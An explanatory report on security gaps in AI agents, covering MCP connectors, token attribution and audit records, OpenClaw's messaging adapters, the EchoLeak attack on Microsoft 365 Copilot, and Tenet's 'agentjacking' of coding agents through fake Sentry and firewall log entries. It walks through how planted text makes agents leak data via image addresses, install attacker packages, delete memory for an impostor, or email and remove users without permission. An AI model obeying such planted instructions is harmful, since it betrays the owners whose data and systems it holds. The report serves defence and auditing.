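# Security blind spots where AI agents connect to tools and message channels, and what a record of data access can do about them

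## How AI agents reach tools, messages and data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, one step at a time, toward a goal someone has set. The model on its own only reads and writes text. To look up an invoice, answer an email or change a file, the agent needs an integration layer, which is software that turns the model's text into an operation on a real system and returns the result. An agent's channels are the routes by which text or data reaches or leaves it, such as email, chat, web pages or tool output.

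Most companies keep some record of who logs in to their systems and what traffic crosses their network. The integration layer sits between those systems and holds credentials for several of them, but often keeps no comparable record. A blind spot is any access or data movement that an organisation cannot see or explain from its existing records.

Until late 2024, developers mostly built a separate connection between each model and each outside system. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) identified the problem that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, replaces this custom work with a shared format. The maker of an AI application builds an MCP client once, the owner of a service builds an MCP server once, and any client can then use any server. A component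 that links an AI application to one outside service is often called a connector, and many connectors are MCP servers. Since December 2025, the protocol has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

Adoption has been very fast, though the available figures each measure something different. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads of the MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against more than 90 million in November 2025. A download is a copy that a developer's machine or an automated build fetches, so the number of users is far smaller. The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted 64,935 distinct servers in the official public registry on 15 November 2026, and AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* put the listings at 78,140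 by 5 December. Many of those may have no users. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for only 24,806 of them, and ten packages accounted for about 65% of the installs it measured.

Tool calls are a closer measure of real use. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls in August 2026 as in January. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's connectors directory had over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day.

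### One request, step by step

In an invented example, Dana works in a wholesaler's accounts department. She types a message asking the company's AI assistant which of Harlow's invoices are overdue.

1. The client, which is the AI application's side of the connection, fetches a list of tools from each MCP server. Each entry holds a name, a description in ordinary prose and a definition of the inputs that the tool accepts. The client merges the lists and puts them into the model's context, meaning all the text that the model has in front of it when it produces its next output.
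2. The model processes Dana's question together with the descriptions. It picks a tool, `find_invoices`, and fills in the arguments: customer "Harlow", status "overdue".
3. The client intercepts that output and sends it as a call to the server that offers the tool.
4. The server checks the call and queries the invoice database, using a credential that the database accepts.
5. The rows come back to the server, which packs them into a reply. The client adds the reply to the context. The model then writes an answer for Dana or makes another call, in which case the loop starts again.

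The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows the same sequence with a weather tool. It also splits the application's side into a host (the whole program) and one client component per server, but "client" is commonly used for both.

The model matched the question about late payment to `find_invoices` by reading the tool's description; nobody at the wholesaler had written a rule for it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason. It says that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that clients should show users the inputs before sending them and log tool usage for audit. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside. The specification uses "must" for the duties it places on servers, which are to check inputs, control access, limit call rates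 and clean outputs, but not to log calls. A developer can therefore follow the standard and keep no record of Dana's call on either the client or the server.

### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run on the user's own machine or remotely. The client starts a local server and exchanges messages with it through the operating system's standard input and output streams, so the messages never cross a network. A common example is a server that reads and writes files on a laptop. A remote server usually runs on the systems of the company whose service it gives access to, and serves many clients over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Sentry, whose software collects error reports from other companies' applications, runs a remote server.

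Local and remote servers carry different risks. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a malicious local server can run any command with those privileges while the user has no view of what it is doing. An administrator watching the company network won't see the exchange between client and server either, only the connections the server opens afterwards. A remote server leaves more of a trail but is open to more callers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web interface like any other and accepts requests from any program able to send them, not just AI assistants.

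### Instructions and data in one stream

When Dana's model writes its answer, its context holds the application maker's standing instructions, her question, the tool descriptions and the rows from the database. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. Vendors mark which part came from whom and train models to give some parts more weight, but training only creates a tendency, which no mechanism enforces.

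Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a value typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and values separately, so that a value can never become a command. A language model has no separate input for values. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, it follows instructions in content, which is also what makes it useful.

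In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no password and no access to the agent's code. Willison gives the example of an email telling someone's assistant that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. Whether a given model follows a given message is a matter of chance, so the attack is hard to test for, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works.

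MCP did not create this weakness, and it does not fix it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, points out that the protocol enforces no boundary between instructions and data. It adds that tool selection relies on free-text descriptions, which the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems never display. An attack that hides instructions in a tool's name, description or input definitions is called tool poisoning. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta that gives servers another way to supply text, by delivering skills (packaged instructions for the model) alongside their tools.

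Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, and that a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. This isolation stops the maker of a calendar connector from browsing Dana's invoices. It does much less against injection, because replies from all the servers enter the same model context. Text in a calendar entry can therefore steer a model that has permission to open the invoice database.

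Willison's 2025 essay also supplied the most widely used warning sign. An agent is open to data theft when it combines what Willison called "the lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Moving data to someone who is not allowed to have it is called exfiltration. Loading an image from a chosen address, or showing the user a link to click, can carry stolen text out just as an email can. At the time, GitHub's official MCP server combined all three conditions by itself because it could read public issues, which anyone could file, read private code, and publish a proposed change.

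There is decent evidence that removing one ingredient helps. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. A user who connects one company's mail server and another company's database server to the same agent has created the combination, and neither company can see it. Willison dismisses filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination altogether. That advice is sound, but it rules out the assistant the wholesaler wanted to buy, one that reads Dana's mail, looks up her invoices and writes to her customers. The test also covers only theft, and an agent with no way to send data out can still follow a planted instruction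 to delete it.

### Tokens, scopes and borrowed identities

The server in step 4 had to present a credential to query the database. This credential is usually a token, a string of characters that lets its holder use a service without logging in again. A token has a scope, the set of actions and data it permits. For example, a scope called `files:read` would let the holder read files but not change them.

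Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains a token for a remote server. The process follows OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates where to get a token and, ideally, which scope the request needs. The client then opens a browser window where the user signs in and approves the access. The client receives a token and attaches it to every later request. This delegates part of the user's authority without sharing the user's password. If the agent later needs a wider scope, the client can ask the user to approve that too.

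Practice can be looser than this. Authorization is optional in MCP, and when a server does not name the scope it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists advertising every available scope as a common mistake. When both happen, a single token grants full access. Such a token is more valuable to a thief, and it also makes the record less useful, because a log entry showing that someone used it does not show what they meant to do. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a tighter arrangement at GitHub, where an MCP server for automated work has read-only access, a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, and a gateway (an intermediary through which tool calls pass) controls which tools the agent can see.

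Dana's token is valid only for the MCP server. The server must not pass it on to the database, so it needs a second credential to connect there. Her name tends to be lost at this step, because it is simplest for an administrator to give the server a single database account, such as `agent-reader`, and use it for everybody. The database then logs `agent-reader` whether the request came from Dana, her manager or an attacker.

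If an outside company holds the data, Dana may be able to give the server a token for her own account there. The company can then log her account, but the server often sends the same client ID whichever AI application made the request, so the company can't tell her office assistant from her coding assistant. Some agents run overnight on their own behalf, with a token that isn't tied to any person. Local servers take their credentials from the machine's environment, and if those include an employee's personal key that the agent uses, the outside service records the agent's actions as the employee's.

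The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids forwarding Dana's token through to the last service, partly because that service's log may then show a different source and identity from those of the server that forwarded the request. So the link between Dana and the database query has to come from the MCP server's own record of which incoming token led to which outgoing query. Without that record, an investigator can at best guess the link from timestamps.

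### What each party can record

After an incident, an investigator needs to know who made the request, which agent acted, which credential it used, which data it acted on, and where the data went. Attribution covers the first three by linking an action to the person, agent and credential behind it.

Here is Dana's call, slightly simplified, as it travels to a remote server:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer k7Qm2x...
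Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_invoices

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "find_invoices",
   "arguments": {"customer": "Harlow", "status": "overdue"},
   "_meta": {"clientInfo": {"name": "office-assistant"}}}}
```

Her question does not appear in it, and her name appears only if the server can work it out from the token. The table shows what each party can record, assuming that the server reaches the database through the shared `agent-reader` account.

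| | Client | MCP server | Network monitor | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Dana, and her exact words | Dana, if the token is hers | The address of a device | `agent-reader` |
| Which agent acted | The application, model and conversation | The name that the client gives itself | Nothing reliable | Only that the MCP server connected |
| With which credential | The token it sent | That token and its own database login | Nothing, if the traffic is encrypted | The `agent-reader` login |
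| On which data | The arguments and the reply | The arguments, the query and the reply | Size and time of the transfer | The query, and the rows if detailed auditing is on |
| Where the data went | Into the model's context, then into any later calls | Back to the client | To the server's address | To the MCP server |

The client's column is by far the fullest because only the client holds both Dana's question and everything that followed from it. But the wholesaler may not have this record itself. If the assistant is a subscription product, the conversation may be stored on the vendor's systems, and what the wholesaler can retrieve depends on the contract. The model may also run on a third company's machines, in which case that company received the invoice rows as soon as they entered the context.

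The second row of the server's column is unreliable, because the name `office-assistant` is the client's own description of itself and any program can send the same words. The network monitor does worst. Since a revision in July 2026, the tool's name travels in a header, where a gateway can read it easily, but encryption hides headers from anyone who only watches the traffic. Shen and colleagues note that even with access to the contents, tools that look for sensitive data leaving a network often do not inspect messages in MCP's format. The database may well keep an audit log, a protected record of who did what to which data, when, and with what result. That log will be accurate, but the user it records will be a piece of software.

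Suppose somebody at Harlow typed a comment into one of its invoices telling any AI assistant to fetch the full customer list and email it to an outside address, and the model does so. The database logs two reads by `agent-reader`, both within its permissions. The email service logs a message from Dana's account, and the network monitor shows encrypted traffic to the usual places. These entries are all accurate, and none would set off an alarm. To find out that Dana asked only about overdue invoices, an investigator would need a record that ties both reads and the email to one conversation and still contains the text of the comment.

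## OpenClaw: one assistant reading many message channels

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It takes questions from whatever chat accounts its owner connects, whereas the wholesaler's assistant took them from employees through a single application. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its present name in January 2026. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 15 supported messaging platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Owners can also give the agent an email account, a browser and a command line. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls OpenClaw highly representative of current agents, because companies often copy or adapt such open-source projects for their own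 products.

### The gateway and its defaults

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway holds the channel connections, settings and credentials. An adapter for each platform receives messages and passes them to the gateway.

A stranger who sends the agent a direct message normally gets a pairing code back, and the agent ignores the message unless the owner approves the code within an hour. The owner can instead list the permitted senders in advance (an allowlist), let anyone write, or turn direct messages off, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. Group chats have their own lists, and the owner can require people to mention the agent by name before it responds.

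The gateway sorts messages into sessions, which are conversations whose history the model receives again at each turn. Every group chat has its own session, but by default all direct messages from all platforms share one, so that an owner can start a task on WhatsApp and continue it in Slack. OpenClaw's *Session Management* warns that if Alice and Bob can both message the agent, Bob could see Alice's private messages, and describes a setting that keeps their conversations separate.

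OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions in text files, which contain long-term notes, daily logs, and instructions on how the agent should behave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

Owners can add skills (packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts) from a public registry called ClawHub. The gateway places a skill's text in the model's context with the same standing as the owner's instructions. OpenClaw stores credentials on disk, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's directory may contain secrets. The directory holds chat logins, tokens for MCP servers and transcripts of past conversations. The default settings for a single trusted owner also let the agent run commands on the machine without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's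 *Security trust model* describes as intentional.

### From a chat message to a stored token

Suppose Ruth, who owns the wholesaler, runs OpenClaw on an office computer. She has given it her token for the accounting system and connected it to her WhatsApp and the company's Nextcloud Talk chat. Ben, a driver, is on the allowlist so he can report deliveries. The example combines today's default settings with a flaw the project has since fixed.

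1. Someone else on the chat server takes Ben's name as their display name and writes to the agent. Nextcloud gives each account a permanent ID, but the adapter also accepts a match on the display name, which any user can change. It lets the message in.
2. The gateway adds the message to the shared session, which already contains Ruth's WhatsApp messages.
3. The model receives the whole conversation, the memory files and the skills. The newest message asks for the customer list.
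4. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, it requests a tool call, and the gateway carries out the call with Ruth's token.
5. The accounting system logs a read by Ruth, and the list goes to the person posing as Ben.

After the adapter's one check, the sender's identity hardly matters. Under the project's trust model, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools, except for some tools reserved for the owner. Security therefore depends heavily on that check, and adapters often got it wrong. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 security advisories (published notices of flaws) in which an adapter trusted a name that its user could change, on platforms including Telegram, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. On Telegram, a stranger can take a username that its holder has given up and gain the access that came with it. Ten more advisories concerned adapters that failed to verify that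 a request had come from the platform. Each adapter's developer had made these decisions separately. According to the analysis, a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 naming flaws.

Anyone admitted through any channel also reaches the same tools, although a company chat with managed accounts and a public messaging app differ in how well they establish who is writing. GitLab's advisory database lists a flaw in which approving someone for direct messages on iMessage also let them through the restriction on group chats. Text from people whom no allowlist admits can reach the model too, because when an approved sender replies to a stranger's message, the model receives the stranger's words by default. The project offers a filter for this, but it treats reports of the behaviour as suggestions for hardening, not as security flaws.

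Even when each person has a separate session, an agent running outside a sandbox (a closed-off area for risky code) can by default read and search every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. The project intends each gateway for one person or one team whose members trust each other, and recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

Separate sessions create a different risk, which *Agents of Chaos* demonstrated. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six OpenClaw agents that had email, Discord accounts and command-line access. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already refused this person, it compared the permanent Discord IDs and refused again. In a new private channel, it had no history of the earlier exchange, so it accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its memory files on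 request. A shared session would have exposed other people's messages to the impostor, but the agent's earlier suspicion did not carry over to the separate one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would partly fix the problem on Discord.

An attack can persist across sessions through an agent's memory. Another researcher, who was not the owner, persuaded an agent to save a link to a document of server rules that the researcher could keep editing. Later edits led the agent to remove people from the Discord server and send emails without permission. These single cases show that such attacks are possible, but don't measure how often they work. In other tests, an agent refused to follow instructions hidden in images, encoded text and fake system commands.

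### Reachable, exploitable and stolen from

Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports that about 245,000 OpenClaw servers were publicly accessible when the security company Cyera disclosed four flaws in April. An outsider could exploit only servers running a vulnerable version, and for some flaws would also need an existing foothold on the server. The most serious flaw, rated 9.6 out of 10, allows writing to files outside a sandbox, so it presumably helps only an attacker who already controls something inside the sandbox. The project has patched all four.

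Attackers can also exploit a server they cannot reach directly. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page obtain the gateway's access token and take control of the machine. This worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, because the owner's browser made the connection. The project fixed the flaw in late January 2026, days before the public disclosure. Accepting only local connections is still a sensible default, and ordinary installations use it, but OpenClaw's *Security* notes that container images, a common way to run software on servers, default to an exposed address.

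Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 and the channel layer for 119. Only 11 concerned text that reaches the model's context, but that count probably understates the problem, because the project closes reports of indirect prompt injection unless they also show a bypass of an access rule or a sandbox.

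The project disputes what such totals mean. In the post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's creator counted 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April. Maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They had rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Many reported only that the agent runs commands, which it is built to do. The rejections depend on the project's own definition of a flaw, but even the 535 published advisories are a large number for less than four months.

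Malicious skills come closest to actual theft. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 on ClawHub in early 2026, and that the count had passed 800 by February, roughly 20% of the registry. The campaign mainly targeted credentials that OpenClaw stored in a plain text file. Auth0 sells login and authorization services, so it has an interest in the diagnosis. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one skill that was presented as a source of financial data but had no such function. Its instructions were to first install a supposedly required program, which was malware. Because users ran the installer themselves, OpenClaw's restrictions on commands never applied.

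The 20% figure is out of date. It implies a registry of about 4,000 skills in February, and by July *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) put the total above 56,000. Attackers were still active in June, when *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch, including two programs that steal data from Macs. A malicious listing is evidence of an attempted attack, but neither the registry counts nor the count of reachable servers establishes how many owners installed one of these skills or lost a credential to it.

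### The project's reply and the position in late 2026

The same post objects that *Agents of Chaos* ran its agents with administrator rights, broad command-line access and no sandboxing, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The objection is partly fair. The study gave some agents administrator rights, and it let people other than the owner talk to them, which the project advises against. But running commands without approval is the documented default for a single owner. According to the project's threat model, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

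The OpenClaw project has made several repairs. The adapters for Nextcloud Talk and Telegram now match permanent IDs, and a repair tool converts old Telegram allowlists. The project moved many functions out of the core into plugins, and it now checks and signs off each release. It also polices ClawHub more actively. In one month its team closed more than 700 moderation issues, though about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged.

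The security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, and fixes in current releases for all that needed them. The auditors repeatedly found permissions that failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next, and single entities with several internal names. Both resemble the identity problems that Suwansathit and colleagues described in April. Five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a missing authorization check, rated high severity, in the Slack component.

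Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added a store for secrets and a sandbox. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that the store does not encrypt secrets on disk and that the sandbox is off by default. The release also added shared cloud sessions, according to Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). The rule of one trusted person or team per gateway is a coherent answer to most of the criticism, but it becomes harder to follow as the product makes sharing easier. It also does not protect a lone owner whose agent reads email from strangers.

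### What researchers have left unstudied

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this whole class of agent in *Clawed and Dangerous*, using OpenClaw as the running example. They ran 14 search queries for work from January 2023 to March 2026, added a few older engineering papers, and kept 50. They sorted each paper by criteria including the type of failure, the stage of development and the trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where assumptions about who is in control may fail. The review names seven, including the points where outside content reaches the agent and where stored memory reaches future sessions.

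The review found 17 papers on outside content reaching the agent, but only three on the organisation's relationship with the people who operate its agents. Of the 12 defence systems it compared, 11 controlled the use of tools and none protected the integrity of memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, the editable rules reached the agent through unprotected memory. None of the ten benchmarks reviewed tested whether an audit record was complete or whether actions or memory entries had a verifiable source.

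This is a survey of papers, 37 of them preprints, so a zero means only that none of the selected papers addressed a property, and some products may still have it. The gap matters to someone choosing an agent because a product can score well on all ten benchmarks and still keep useless records. Chen and colleagues open with an invented case in which an agent leaks its owner's credentials and, as with the comment in Harlow's invoice, nothing unusual appears in the logs.

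### What an owner can look up afterwards

OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger, and OpenClaw's *Audit history* states the ledger's limits plainly. By default, the ledger records each agent run and each tool action. Records of messages and of the identity behind each run are off until the owner enables them.

| What Ruth wants to know | Default ledger | With both optional records on |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent ran, when, and how it ended | Yes | Yes |
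| Which tool it used | The tool's name and the outcome | The same |
| Which data it read | No | No |
| Who sent the message | Sometimes, from the session's identifier, but not if people share a session | A coded identity, if the adapter can vouch for the sender |
| Where the answer went | No | A coded destination and delivery result, for most messages |

The ledger never stores messages, tool inputs or tool results. Those are in the session transcripts, which OpenClaw also keeps by default, so Ruth could probably find the request for the customer list and the reply. She would need the identity record to establish who made the request. If that record was turned on, she should be able to check Ben's permanent ID against the coded one in the record and see that they don't match. But when the gateway combines messages from several people into one run, it records the sender as unknown.

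OpenClaw's transcripts have also been misleading. GitLab's database lists a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as if the user had typed them, without recording where they came from.

Both records also sit on the machine where the agent runs commands. Unless the owner isolates the agent, an attacker who influences it could presumably get it to alter or delete them. The project fixed a related weakness in April. According to OSV, a public database of software flaws, a manipulated model could make lasting changes to the gateway's settings, including where the gateway sent its monitoring data. The project says that the ledger is not a complete archive for compliance and that a missing entry proves nothing. It recommends sending records to an external system.

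Even a complete identity record would name the person whose message started a run, though someone else's words may have steered it. If Ruth asks for a summary of her inbox and an email in it contains a planted instruction, the record names Ruth. By default, the gateway also starts a run every 30 minutes to check for pending work, without a message from anyone. An instruction saved in a memory file can take effect long after it was planted. The ledger returns nothing older than 30 days, so the entry for the conversation in which the instruction was planted may have expired by the time the agent acts on it. Only the transcript would then remain, if nobody has deleted it.

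## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Sentry: outside text that steers an agent

An OpenClaw owner can open the transcripts on their own disk, but many companies use an assistant that runs on a vendor's systems, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Outlook, Word and Teams. The vendor builds the defences and keeps the fullest record. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Copilot send a company's internal data to a stranger. A year later, another team planted instructions in error reports and got coding agents to run its code on developers' computers. Almost every step in both attacks used the software as it was designed to work.

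### EchoLeak: an email in Copilot's context

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's context. That mail includes messages from outside the company, so the search can retrieve them alongside internal documents.

Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, built an attack on this behaviour, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Its number in the public list of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the chain of events. If Dana's wholesaler had used Copilot at the time, the attack could have gone like this:

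1. An outsider sends Dana an email. It is plain text with no attachment, and it reads like an ordinary business request.
2. Some days later, Dana asks Copilot about the terms the wholesaler has agreed with Harlow. The search brings the outsider's email into the context together with the internal files.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the context, writes them into the web address of an image, and puts the image in its answer.
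4. Dana's Outlook or Teams window displays the answer and automatically requests the image. The stolen details travel inside the address.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the image from the outsider's server. The outsider then reads the details in that server's list of incoming requests.

Dana would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image in it.

Microsoft had three defences, and Aim Labs got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email's wording addressed its human reader and the classifier let it through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only those written in the most common notation. A browser rule allowed images to load only from a list of approved addresses, but the Teams service was on that list and would fetch any other address included in a request.

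The weakness in the approved list is relevant well beyond Copilot. An approved list limits exfiltration only if no service on it forwards requests elsewhere, and a large platform has many services that do, such as link previews. An administrator reviewing Copilot's list would have seen a Microsoft address and had no reason to remove it.

Press reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. Dana had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, but she did not have to open the email or click on anything. An older attack on the same product required a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, which it dates to February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as another case of the "lethal trifecta".

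### Microsoft's fix and its statement on customers

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its research. Microsoft reported no known exploitation. It also said that attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), though both ratings are based on an attacker who needs no account and no action by the victim.

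Nothing suggests that Microsoft's statement is wrong, but customers could do little to check it. The last request ran from a Microsoft server to the outsider's server, so it would not have crossed the customer's network. About four months also passed between the report and the fix. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working AI product, though the theft they document is Aim Labs' own demonstration.

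They mainly recommend keeping outside text apart from internal text. One way is to put markers around an external email and instruct the model not to follow anything between them, but this helps only as far as the model follows that instruction. A firmer option is to keep external mail out of Copilot's context altogether, which Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers do. Copilot can then miss relevant messages, a serious drawback for somebody in Dana's job, whose questions are mostly about what customers have written. Labels that software enforces, as in the research system FIDES, would not depend on the model following instructions.

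Blocking the route by which data leaves sacrifices less functionality. An assistant loses very little if it never loads images from addresses the model has written, and the theft in step 4 then fails even if the model has followed every instruction in the email. The email could still distort the answer itself, for example by giving Dana the wrong payment terms.

### Sentry: an error report that anyone can file

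Companies expect strangers to write to their mailboxes, but they are less likely to realize that strangers can also write to many error logs.

When a website fails, the report to Sentry has to come from the visitor's browser, so the company that runs the site puts a short identifier called a DSN (data source name) in the page's code. Anyone can find the DSN in the page's source and use it to submit reports, but not to read them. Sentry documents the DSN as safe to publish, which was reasonable when the people reading the reports were developers and a false report was a nuisance to them.

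Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack on coding agents, which edit code and run commands. An outsider copies the DSN from a company's website and submits an invented error that includes text formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. Later, a developer at the company asks the agent to deal with open Sentry issues. The agent calls Sentry's MCP server, receives the false report and runs the recommended command, which installs a package of the attacker's code.

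That code runs with the developer's privileges, so it can reach any keys and tokens on the machine, including those for cloud services and the company's private source code. Tenet calls the attack "agentjacking". It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the text arrives through a tool the company chose and trusts. A developer who doubts a report can check whether the application really crashed, but according to Tenet, the agent could not tell a real crash from an invented one.

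### How Tenet tested it

Tenet tested the technique with its own package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that it worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Three widely circulated figures from this work differ in how much they establish.

| Figure | What Tenet counted | What it leaves open |
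|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with an exposed DSN that accepts reports | Whether they have an agent that reads the reports |
| More than 100 agents | Agents that acted on a planted error | How many agents received one and did nothing |
| 85% success rate | Successful attempts across popular coding agents | The number of attempts, and the rate for each agent |

The figure of 2,388, from Tenet's own post, is the number of organisations an attacker could write to. Sentry DSNs are public by design, so the number mostly reflects how many websites use Sentry and how hard Tenet searched.

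The count of agents is better evidence because code actually ran. In its post, Tenet reports more than 100 agents in "controlled testing" and confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead gives the figure as more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one company may run many agents, but on either count the attack worked outside a laboratory.

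*New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the 85% success rate to Tenet and applies it to the most popular agents together. Without the number of attempts, the figure supports only the claim that the attack usually worked in Tenet's trials. It can't be used to compare agents or to estimate the success rate at a company whose developers approve each command by hand.

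Muncaster also reports that the agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This is directly relevant to the idea of putting markers around outside text. A company that relied on such instructions alone would have been open to this attack, though nothing in the account suggests that the instructions are useless.

### Sentry's response, and whose flaw it is

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. SC Media reports that Sentry added a content filter and that a broader fix remains difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands. The filter was a sensible quick measure, but carefully worded text may get past it, as happened with Microsoft's classifier.

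Sentry could not simply close the channel either. Visitors' browsers need the DSN to report crashes, so Sentry cannot keep it secret. Sentry could mark more clearly which parts of a reply an outsider may have written, but the model might still follow instructions in those parts.

Tenet attributes the flaw to both the models and the MCP server that passes the reports on as trusted output. It concludes that the attack can now be caught only on the machine while the agent is running. That conclusion suits Tenet's business, since it specialises in agent security and has released a tool called Agent-JackStop for this purpose. Ordinary precautions would also help. A company can run coding agents in a sandbox that contains no cloud keys, restrict installations to packages it has already reviewed, or require a developer to approve each command. Approval is probably the weakest of these, because the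 planted command looks like routine advice and a busy developer may accept it.

### When the firewall's log carries the message

In August, Tenet extended the technique to other records. At the DEF CON hacker conference, its researchers demonstrated what they call "ghostjacking" on agents connected to Sentry, Datadog (a monitoring service) and Cloudflare (which shields websites from hostile traffic).

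In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block. According to SC Media, the attacker puts instructions in the part of the request where a browser normally identifies itself. The firewall correctly blocks the request and logs it, including the instructions. When somebody later asks an agent to review the errors, the agent reads the log and may act on them.

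Tenet says that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable (Coker, 2026, *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*). It also found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys of the kind that websites publish. As with the DSNs, a published key shows only that an outsider can write to the log. The security adviser Jeff Brown lists other records that outsiders can write to, including support tickets, fraud alerts and mailboxes for reporting abuse (IANS, 2026, *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands*). He advises treating these systems as open to anyone and limiting what an agent may do with what it reads there.

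This complicates the case for better logging. Companies increasingly want an agent to read their logs because no person can keep up with them. If a log quotes outsiders' text, that text can steer the agent, so an agent that can change firewall settings or run commands should not read that log.

### ChatGPT: three more ways out

OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example of the state of hosted assistants in late 2026. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for data to leak from it, which OpenAI has then closed.

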